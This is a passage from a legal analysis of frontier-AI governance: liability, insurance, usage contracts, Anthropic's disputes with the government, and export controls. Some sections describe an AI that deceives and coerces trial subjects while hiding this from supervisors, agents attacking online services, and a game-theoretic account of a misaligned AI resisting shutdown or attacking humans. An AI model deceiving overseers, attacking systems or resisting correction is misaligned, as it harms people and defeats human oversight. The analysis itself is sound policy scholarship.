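Weil's solution is to make a developer pay after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then harms 100 people. The accident shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a similar system with more ambitious goals might have waited for a chance to do far more damage.

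Suppose an incident causes $100 million of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is:

$10 trillion × 1/10,000 = $1 billion

The court would award the victims $100 million in compensation and add $1 billion in punitive damages. No company could have paid for the $10 trillion catastrophe if it had happened, so Weil's method collects the expected cost while the company still has money.

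The extra award depends heavily on the probability. It would be $10 billion at 1 in 1,000 and $10 million at 1 in a million. Insurers and official analysts once differed by a factor of 50 in their estimates of the risk of a reactor accident, and they knew much more about reactors than anyone knows about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If two expert witnesses disagreed by that much, one estimate could imply an extra award of $1 billion and the other $50 billion.

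Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk assumes some probability, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. Both points are fair, but a jury has to choose one number, while a regulator can often act without a precise figure. For example, spending $1 million to isolate a test network is worthwhile whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, provided that it removes much of the risk.

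The award may also be too small even if the probability is right. Suppose only one in ten equally dangerous deployments causes a smaller accident that leads to a judgment. A developer then expects to pay $100 million for a risk that costs society $1 billion. To correct this, the court would have to add $10 billion to each judgment. Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if such accidents are unlikely. Courts would also have to avoid charging the developer twice if the same deployment caused two accidents.

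Existing law also limits punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which Weil expects few victims of AI to prove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would rarely be constitutional. An extra $1 billion might survive, since it is ten times the $100 million in compensation. In Weil's drug trial example, the punitive damages are $2 billion, which is 200 times the $10 million in compensation.

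The Court did uphold a ratio of 526 to 1 in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and a $10 trillion loss would fall almost entirely on such people. Weil thinks state courts could drop the recklessness requirement themselves, but they cannot change these constitutional limits. A legislature might do better to collect the $1 billion as a public charge, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines might then apply.

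Large awards would also give companies more reason to hide small incidents. In the illustrative case, a developer that conceals its role saves $1.1 billion instead of $100 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even ordinary negligence law can discourage companies from investigating and recording risks, because victims may later use the records against them. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious reason not to rely on liability alone, since the public depends on developers to discover new dangers. LASST's complaint already draws on OpenAI's account of its test.

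Harm is harder to hide when an outsider notices it, as Hugging Face did. But OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May, and the attack came to light only after the July break-in. Near misses inside a company would be even easier to hide. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or counting such work as evidence of care. Weil's punitive damages would probably need a similar duty to report incidents, with penalties large enough that hiding one would not be worth the risk.

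### Treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous

Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, wants courts or state legislatures to apply strict liability, the existing rule for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, to advanced AI models. He argues that these models have hacking abilities that no safeguard can fully contain, so some danger remains even if everyone is careful. Under strict liability, a jury wouldn't have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care meant. Porcaro would let a victim recover the full loss from either the company hosting the model or the user.

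The Hugging Face break-in is a weaker example than Porcaro suggests, because proper isolation might have prevented it. He admits that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical injury and property damage, not stolen data. Courts also consider whether an activity is common, and while few companies train frontier models, many people use them.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Ramakrishnan objects to making developers strictly liable for all misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it might withdraw a service that helps many honest students.

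Strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that its supporters overlook how liability rules affect insurance. Geistfeld concludes that potential victims may lose more than they gain in safety if strict liability makes their insurance against injury much more expensive. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would ask what risk remains after reasonable precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. By that test, strict liability seems better suited to isolated accidents than to a catastrophe that would ruin every insurer at once.

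Porcaro's proposal is more convincing if it covers only certain activities, as *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) recommends for AI liability generally. A legislature could impose strict liability on companies that test hacking agents without their usual safeguards. Such tests are rare, the company controls them, and ordinary users would lose nothing. The law would have to cover financial loss and stolen data, or a victim like Hugging Face might still recover nothing.

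### What insurers exclude and what shareholders can lose

Many general liability policies did not mention AI, which left businesses unsure whether they were covered. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. WR Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI in some professional and directors' policies. In 2025 AIG and Great American also asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

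Other insurers sell AI cover separately, and in 2025 some at Lloyd's of London began covering businesses whose chatbots make costly mistakes. An insurer can test a chatbot and measure its error rate, but it can't test for a catastrophe in the same way. AI has no equivalent of the nuclear insurance pool, so if a developer's policy excludes AI harm, a victim may be able to claim only against the developer's own money.

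Press reports in October 2025 said that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. If it applied, $300 million would cover the $100 million of compensation in the illustrative case. It would not cover the extra $1 billion of punitive damages, because California, where OpenAI is based, forbids insurers from paying them. Weil's proposals for punitive damages and compulsory insurance therefore conflict. Unless the legislature changes that rule, compulsory insurance could not make a developer pay in advance, through its premiums, for the catastrophic part of the risk.

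Shareholders have less to lose than the company's victims because limited liability lets courts take a company's assets but normally not its shareholders' other wealth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering a release with a 99% chance of adding $20 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion loss. The shareholders' expected gain is $19.8 billion and their expected loss is $1 billion, so they favour the release. Society's expected gain is the same, but its expected loss is $50 billion.

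Investors who own shares across the whole economy would have more reason to object, because a $5 trillion loss would damage their other investments. A founder with most of his wealth in the developer would not have this reason, and he may control the decision.

In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay for a company's torts in proportion to their holdings. An investor with 1% of this developer would then owe $49 billion after the catastrophe, on top of losing the shares. Few investors could pay that much, and wealthy ones might sell their shares to people with fewer assets.

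## Contracts and property rights as controls on frontier AI

A developer holds the weights of its AI model, so it can choose who runs the model, and on what terms, before the model does any damage. Much of the day-to-day control over frontier AI comes from this ordinary use of property and contract law.

### Selling access instead of copies

Developers that keep their weights private can protect them as trade secrets. American law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can sue an employee or hacker who takes the weights, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. But trade secret law does not stop a rival from building an equally good model through its own research. If a thief spreads the weights across the internet, the secret is lost, and the developer may have no claim against people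 who innocently download them later.

Most customers of frontier AI developers never receive a copy of the model. They send requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, which return the model's answers. They also accept a usage policy that forbids uses such as making weapons. If a customer breaks the policy, the developer can close the account without going to court. Suing would often be pointless, because a customer who uses a chatbot to plan a robbery, for example, causes the developer almost no loss that it could claim as damages.

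In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule protects the developer, since nobody may run the model without the developer's consent. This veto resembles a licensing authority's, except that the developer earns money by granting consent.

Some developers now give different customers different capabilities. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. It briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access, and later gave access to government partners. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, so early access gives defenders time to fix those flaws.

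OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

Staged release works somewhat like the select agent system, except that a company does the vetting. The company also writes the criteria and can loosen them when a competitor releases something better. Rejected applicants cannot appeal to anyone. Vetting also offers little protection if someone hacks an approved customer's systems.

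### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Meta and several Chinese developers have published the weights of some models. Outside researchers can study how these models work, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. Developers cannot cut off people who run their own copies, which benefits honest users but also makes misuse harder to stop.

| What the developer can do | Customer uses the developer's servers | Customer has a private copy | Anyone can download the weights |
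|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Yes | Only if the customer allows it | No |
| Block a request | Yes | Only through training | Only through training, which users can undo |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only with the customer's help | No |
| Sue over a forbidden use | Yes | Yes | Only if it finds the user and the licence binds them |
| Keep the weights as a trade secret | Yes | Yes, if the customer keeps them secret | No |

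Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, often for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. The developer can then rely only on its licence, and some licences allow nearly any use. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military uses, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

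A licence for model weights may also bind fewer people than it appears to. Copyright would bind everyone who has a copy, but American copyright protects only human authorship, and an algorithm sets the weights. If weights have no copyright, the licence is only a contract and binds only people who accepted it, which may exclude someone who got the file from a friend.

### Why outsiders cannot enforce the terms

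The people most at risk from a dangerous model are usually not parties to these contracts. American courts let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give that person a right under it, and developers' terms commonly exclude such rights.

Suppose a customer uses a model to design a pathogen, which the developer's usage policy forbids, and people in a nearby town fall ill. They can sue the customer in tort, and perhaps the developer for negligence, but they cannot sue either for breaking the policy. They also would have had no right to object if the developer had deleted the ban the day before. To have a say in the policy, they would need their own contract with the developer, and bargaining with everyone at risk would be far too expensive.

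### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is a customer powerful enough to challenge a developer's terms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the department use Claude, the company's main model, to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person deciding to strike.

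The department used a special version of Claude on systems that Anthropic could not see into. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery, and called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". This arrangement belongs in the middle column of the table.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

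On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act this way would have replaced Anthropic's right to refuse with, at most, a right to payment. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

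The government's best argument is that it needs a reliable supplier, since a commander cannot negotiate with one in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call for permission when it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. These concerns are a good reason to buy from another company, but they do not by themselves justify stopping other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

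The government did more than change supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic feared the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

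### Two courts, two answers

The two statutes led to separate lawsuits. One statute, 10 USC 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism of the government and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that on 4 March, after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

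The other statute, 41 USC 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. In March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to suspend its designation under this statute on an emergency basis, and the court refused on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly limited financial loss to one company against having courts manage military technology during an active conflict.

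On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), Judge Katsas noted that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulating it, whatever the developer's motive.

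The courts also seem to disagree about what Anthropic could do. Lin found that it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, while Katsas, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, thought it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both can be right, because Anthropic could not access or alter a model after delivery but could train the next version to refuse more. The department would have a chance to notice, however, because it tests each new version before using it.

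The majority has a fair textual point, since Congress wrote "adversary" in one statute and "any person" in the other. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, so it would be natural to read it as covering similar conduct. The majority's reading is also so broad that almost any major developer could qualify, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Henderson, dissenting, objected that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

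The opinions contradict each other more than their immediate effects do. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures, while the department may keep Claude out of its own contracts and its contractors' work on them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

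Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make the department accept its terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, a developer can restrict how customers use its model, but it cannot stop them from finding a more willing supplier.

### Why voluntary safety promises rarely bind

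The usage policy was part of a contract, but a safety policy that a company publishes on its website usually isn't. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, or if somebody reasonably relied on it and lost out as a result. A person who merely felt safer because a developer had promised to be careful would struggle to prove a loss. Safety policies also tend to use vague words such as "adequate", and the company can normally rewrite them whenever it likes.

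In February 2026, Anthropic revised a policy that had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. But it means Anthropic abandoned the promise in just the situation where keeping it would have been expensive. No outsider had an obvious legal claim to stop the change.

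The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has a similar weakness. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and courts do not normally enforce agreements that the parties did not intend to be legally binding. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord may still have some effect, because a company that dismisses its auditor will have to explain itself to journalists, investors and perhaps Congress.

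Regulators can act against a company that lies about its safety practices, and investors can sue if the lie costs them money. Neither remedy helps much when a company openly changes those practices.

A developer that wanted to bind itself could make its promise to somebody with a reason to sue. For example, in return for cheap electricity, it could promise a state government that it will pause if an independent auditor finds its security inadequate. The state could then ask a court to enforce the pause, and the developer could not change the terms alone. But the state could agree to drop the condition, and might do so if it wanted the jobs or the model.

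Legislation can impose duties on developers without their agreement. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Letting AI systems own property and make contracts

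The contracts discussed so far have been between people or companies. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law let some AI systems make contracts, own property and bring basic tort claims themselves. The proposal concerns future systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. At least some of these systems will probably have goals that people do not share. Salib and Goldstein aim to protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

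Salib and Goldstein start from a conflict between people and an AI system with the wrong goals. People would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would resist because either would stop it from achieving its goals. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first. The payoffs in the table are illustrative and are not Salib and Goldstein's own figures. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

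| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 50, 50 without trade; 80, 80 with trade | 0, 70 |
| Humans attack | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

Without trade, humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 70 instead of 50 if the other stays peaceful, and 20 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack and get 20 each, although each would have got 50 if both had stayed peaceful.

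*AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) points out that people and an AI could not avoid conflict by signing a peace treaty, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, since it already expects people to switch it off. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off would also fail, because people could not credibly promise to respect that right.

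Salib and Goldstein propose a long series of small deals. For example, people might give an AI system computing power in exchange for help curing a cancer. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. If future trade is worth 30 to each side, peace yields 80 and a surprise attack only 70. The AI would also need property rights to keep what it earns, and tort claims so that people could not extract concessions by threatening it. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary.

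Trade makes peace possible in this example, but it does not guarantee it. If one side expects an attack, attacking is still the better response, because it pays 20 instead of 0. Let *q* be the chance, in the AI's view, that humans will attack. The AI prefers peace if

80(1 − *q*) > 70(1 − *q*) + 20*q*

which is true only when *q* is below one third. If trade were worth 200 to the AI instead of 30, it would prefer peace as long as *q* was below 90%. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be astronomical, so they could reply that a good deal of mistrust would not matter.

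### An AI system that could win

The argument is weaker for an AI system that could win easily. If a surprise attack were worth 95 to the system, it would do better to attack than to accept peace worth 80, even if it were certain that humans would never attack.

Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can repair a machine in an hour, but could earn $1,000 in that hour by doing research. A person needs five hours for the repair and charges $50 an hour. The AI system comes out $750 ahead if it pays the person $250 and does the research. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the incentive for peace fails only when humans no longer have a meaningful comparative advantage.

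That seems too optimistic. Comparative advantage explains why the AI system would rather hire the person than do the repair itself, but it assumes that the person keeps their property. A system able to seize the land and electricity that support human workers would gain by doing so if it could earn more from them than it saves on repairs. Its time may also stop being scarce, because if it can run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it has no reason to pay anyone $250. The proposal therefore looks most useful for systems that could do serious damage but would lose a lot in a war.

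An AI system might also doubt that its rights would be enforced, because human judges and juries would decide the disputes, and governments have often confiscated the property of unpopular groups even when this hurt their own economies. Repeated trade can partly make up for weak enforcement, because a party that cheats loses future deals. But a system that expects its developer to replace it in six months has few deals to lose, unless it cares what happens to its successor.

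Salib and Goldstein argue that ownership would also make AI systems easier to deter, because a system with property has something for a court to take. But AI systems, like companies, can be judgment-proof, and a system that can copy itself might keep its money in one copy and do its dangerous work through another. Before taking that money, a court would have to decide whether the copies were one owner or several.

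The proposal would also require the law to limit developers' control of their own weights, because a right to own property is worth little to an AI system if its developer can claim everything it earns or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein would prefer a ban on powerful AI agents until developers can make them reliably safe, but they doubt that it would work worldwide.

### Public ownership of frontier AI

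Other proposals would give the developer's property rights to the state, as Congress did with nuclear material in 1946. The technology entrepreneur Charles Jennings called for nationalisation in a 2023 essay for Politico. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single international institution the exclusive right to develop the most advanced systems. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) instead proposes government-built models alongside private ones, which would leave private developers' rights alone.

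A state developer would not need to win customers, so it could delay a release without losing revenue to a domestic rival. If private development were illegal, inspectors could treat any large private training run as a violation without judging whether it was safe. A government can also raise far more money for victims than a company. But a government might race against foreign governments as hard as companies race against each other.

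Victims might find a government harder to sue than a private developer. The United States has let people sue it for ordinary negligence since 1946, but not over officials' policy judgements, which could easily include a decision to release a model. Regulation may also suffer when the owner regulates itself. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in the 1970s, partly because those two roles conflicted.

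The strongest objection concerns government power. A private developer can refuse to let the government use its model for mass surveillance, as Anthropic did, though it may be penalized for refusing. Employees of a state developer could protest or resign, but they would not own the model. Hegseth's side of the dispute suggests the reply that elected officials have a better claim than company executives to make military decisions. That reply is persuasive only if courts and legislators can restrain those officials. Relying on such restraint would be risky, since the D.C. Circuit's judges split two to one over how far the supply chain statute restrains the secretary.

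Nationalisation would also be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation and the leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A president would probably need authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman could not seize steel mills without it.

A cheaper option is a "golden share", which lets a government veto particular company decisions without buying the whole company. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government block the publication of model weights or a sale to a foreign buyer. But the government would also be a major customer, and it could offer not to use its veto in return for the contract terms it wanted.

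## Government powers to halt a frontier AI model

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Department of Commerce barred the company from letting foreigners use them. This forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from all customers, even though the government owned no share in the company. No American statute expressly lets an official halt a frontier model, so the department used export law.

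### The order of 12 June

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), Amazon reportedly gave the Trump administration a report on one, and the White House became concerned that China could gain access to Mythos 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

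Anthropic received a letter from the department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had placed both models under export controls for every location outside the United States and for foreign persons inside it. The controls covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026).

Although the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, the company disabled the models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

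Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. A week later, the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court in Washington, D.C. The episode ended on 30 June, when the administration lifted the controls after 18 days. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standoff that affected AI politics around the world.

### How a letter can create a licence requirement

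The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods. The bureau usually controls a product by adding it to a public list, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without prior public comment. The bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

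Formally, then, the order required prior approval, rather than imposing a ban, for a product that Anthropic had lawfully sold without permission that morning. The company could have applied for a licence, but serving any foreign user before receiving one would have risked a violation. Wilful violations of the 2018 Act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The department relied on the "deemed export" concept to reach foreigners inside the United States. If an American engineer shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California, the regulations treat this as an export to China. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

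Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. One restricts exports for military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It would have stopped a Canadian hospital from using Fable 5, which is hard to justify under this provision. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits AI better, but the department must still show that something was exported.

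### Is using a model an export?

When a foreigner uses an American model, there are three things the developer might be exporting.

| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle the file, and foreign recipients of a copy | It would not reach ordinary customers |
| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive them | The letter named no such answers |
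| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Users never receive the underlying technology |

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers model weights the clearest fit for a control on technology, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to weights would mainly have kept foreign researchers from their own work, including some Anthropic might have needed to fix the flaw.

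Rozenshtein thinks the regulations could also cover dangerous answers, since they define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some cyberattack tools. But as Harvard Law Review points out, the letter restricted the two models as a whole. Most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing to do with cyberattacks, and an answer does not exist until someone requests it.

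The broadest theory treats any use of the model as an export. However, under a 2016 rule, a company does not "release" technology merely by giving someone potential access to it. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The bill would be largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

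The department's best answer is probably distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Access can therefore transfer some of a model's abilities even if the weights stay where they are, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this to its models. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule leaves out that version. Distillation would also be a better reason to limit how many questions one customer may ask than to ban a foreign student who asks ten.

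Other statutes don't clearly fill the gap. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency powers law that authorizes them exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Legion Legaltech argued this in its complaint. A separate executive order on communications technology mainly concerns imports.

A company also has few ways to challenge an export order in court. The 2018 Act exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would have struggled to win by showing only that officials had misjudged the evidence.

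### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak on Fable 5, and that the jailbreak amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the export order was a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow flaw that exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said that the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

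The benefit of withdrawing Fable 5 depended on how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Withdrawal protected almost nobody if GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, but it might have prevented serious damage if Fable 5 could turn a vulnerability into a working attack, as Sacks's phrase suggests. The public evidence is inconclusive. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if the danger was as grave as Sacks said.

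Nationality was also a poor guide to who might misuse the model, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and so had to cut off everyone. If it had been able to check, it could have obeyed the order and left the flawed model available to hundreds of millions of people in the United States.

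### Why agencies need clear authority from Congress

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) had concluded nine months earlier that no existing agency could require approval for AI models in general. Their main reason was the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency read this as allowing limits that would push the industry from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to let an agency restructure the electricity market. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the same reasoning to AI, in which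 private investment passed $100 billion in 2024.

A second decision, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), makes vague statutes less useful to agencies. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Congress does not have to list every measure an AI regulator could take, but Mark and Scher say the statute must clearly include powers such as blocking the publication of weights.

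They doubt that the Defense Production Act would let the government halt a model. The Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of private ones, stop people from hoarding scarce materials and demand information from companies. These powers help the government obtain things it needs, so they would suit Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic supply Claude more than they would suit an order to withdraw a model. The government might be able to use the Act to make developers report large training runs, but a reporting duty does not stop a release.

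Bullock (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, was more hopeful and listed the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the emergency powers law among the most promising existing tools. The June order shows that both views can be partly right. Officials used the export regulations to take two models off the market in an evening, but their authority was doubtful enough that a court might well have ruled against them.

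A government order can be effective for a while even if its legal authority is doubtful. A company that defies the order risks prosecution, and a lawsuit may take longer than the order lasts. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did when it upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Legal uncertainty is therefore more likely to undermine a permanent licensing system than an 18-day emergency order.

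Mark and Scher think a system of prior approval, modelled on those for aircraft, new drugs and nuclear reactors, would be lawful if Congress created it in clear terms and dealt with the free speech objections. Congress would also need to specify when a developer becomes entitled to release a model, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process generally requires a fair procedure before officials take away something a person is entitled to. They worry more about speed, because an agency usually has to publish a draft rule, consider comments and defend the final rule in court, by which time the models may have changed.

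### The law in force

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it asks developers for early access to their models. Testing is voluntary, and the order says the government is not creating a licensing regime. This disclaimer was a statement of policy that the administration could abandon, and on 12 June it imposed a licence requirement on one company.

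By late July the White House had sent developers a draft of its voluntary testing standards. It was also considering an independent regulator, partly modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Congress has still not formally authorized the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The center can tell a developer that a model is dangerous but has no power to block its release.

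State laws mostly require disclosure. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The original version also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that ban. Illinois passed a closely related law in 2026, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* discusses alongside the federal proposals. In California and New York, the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the rules, but no state official has a specific power to switch off a model.

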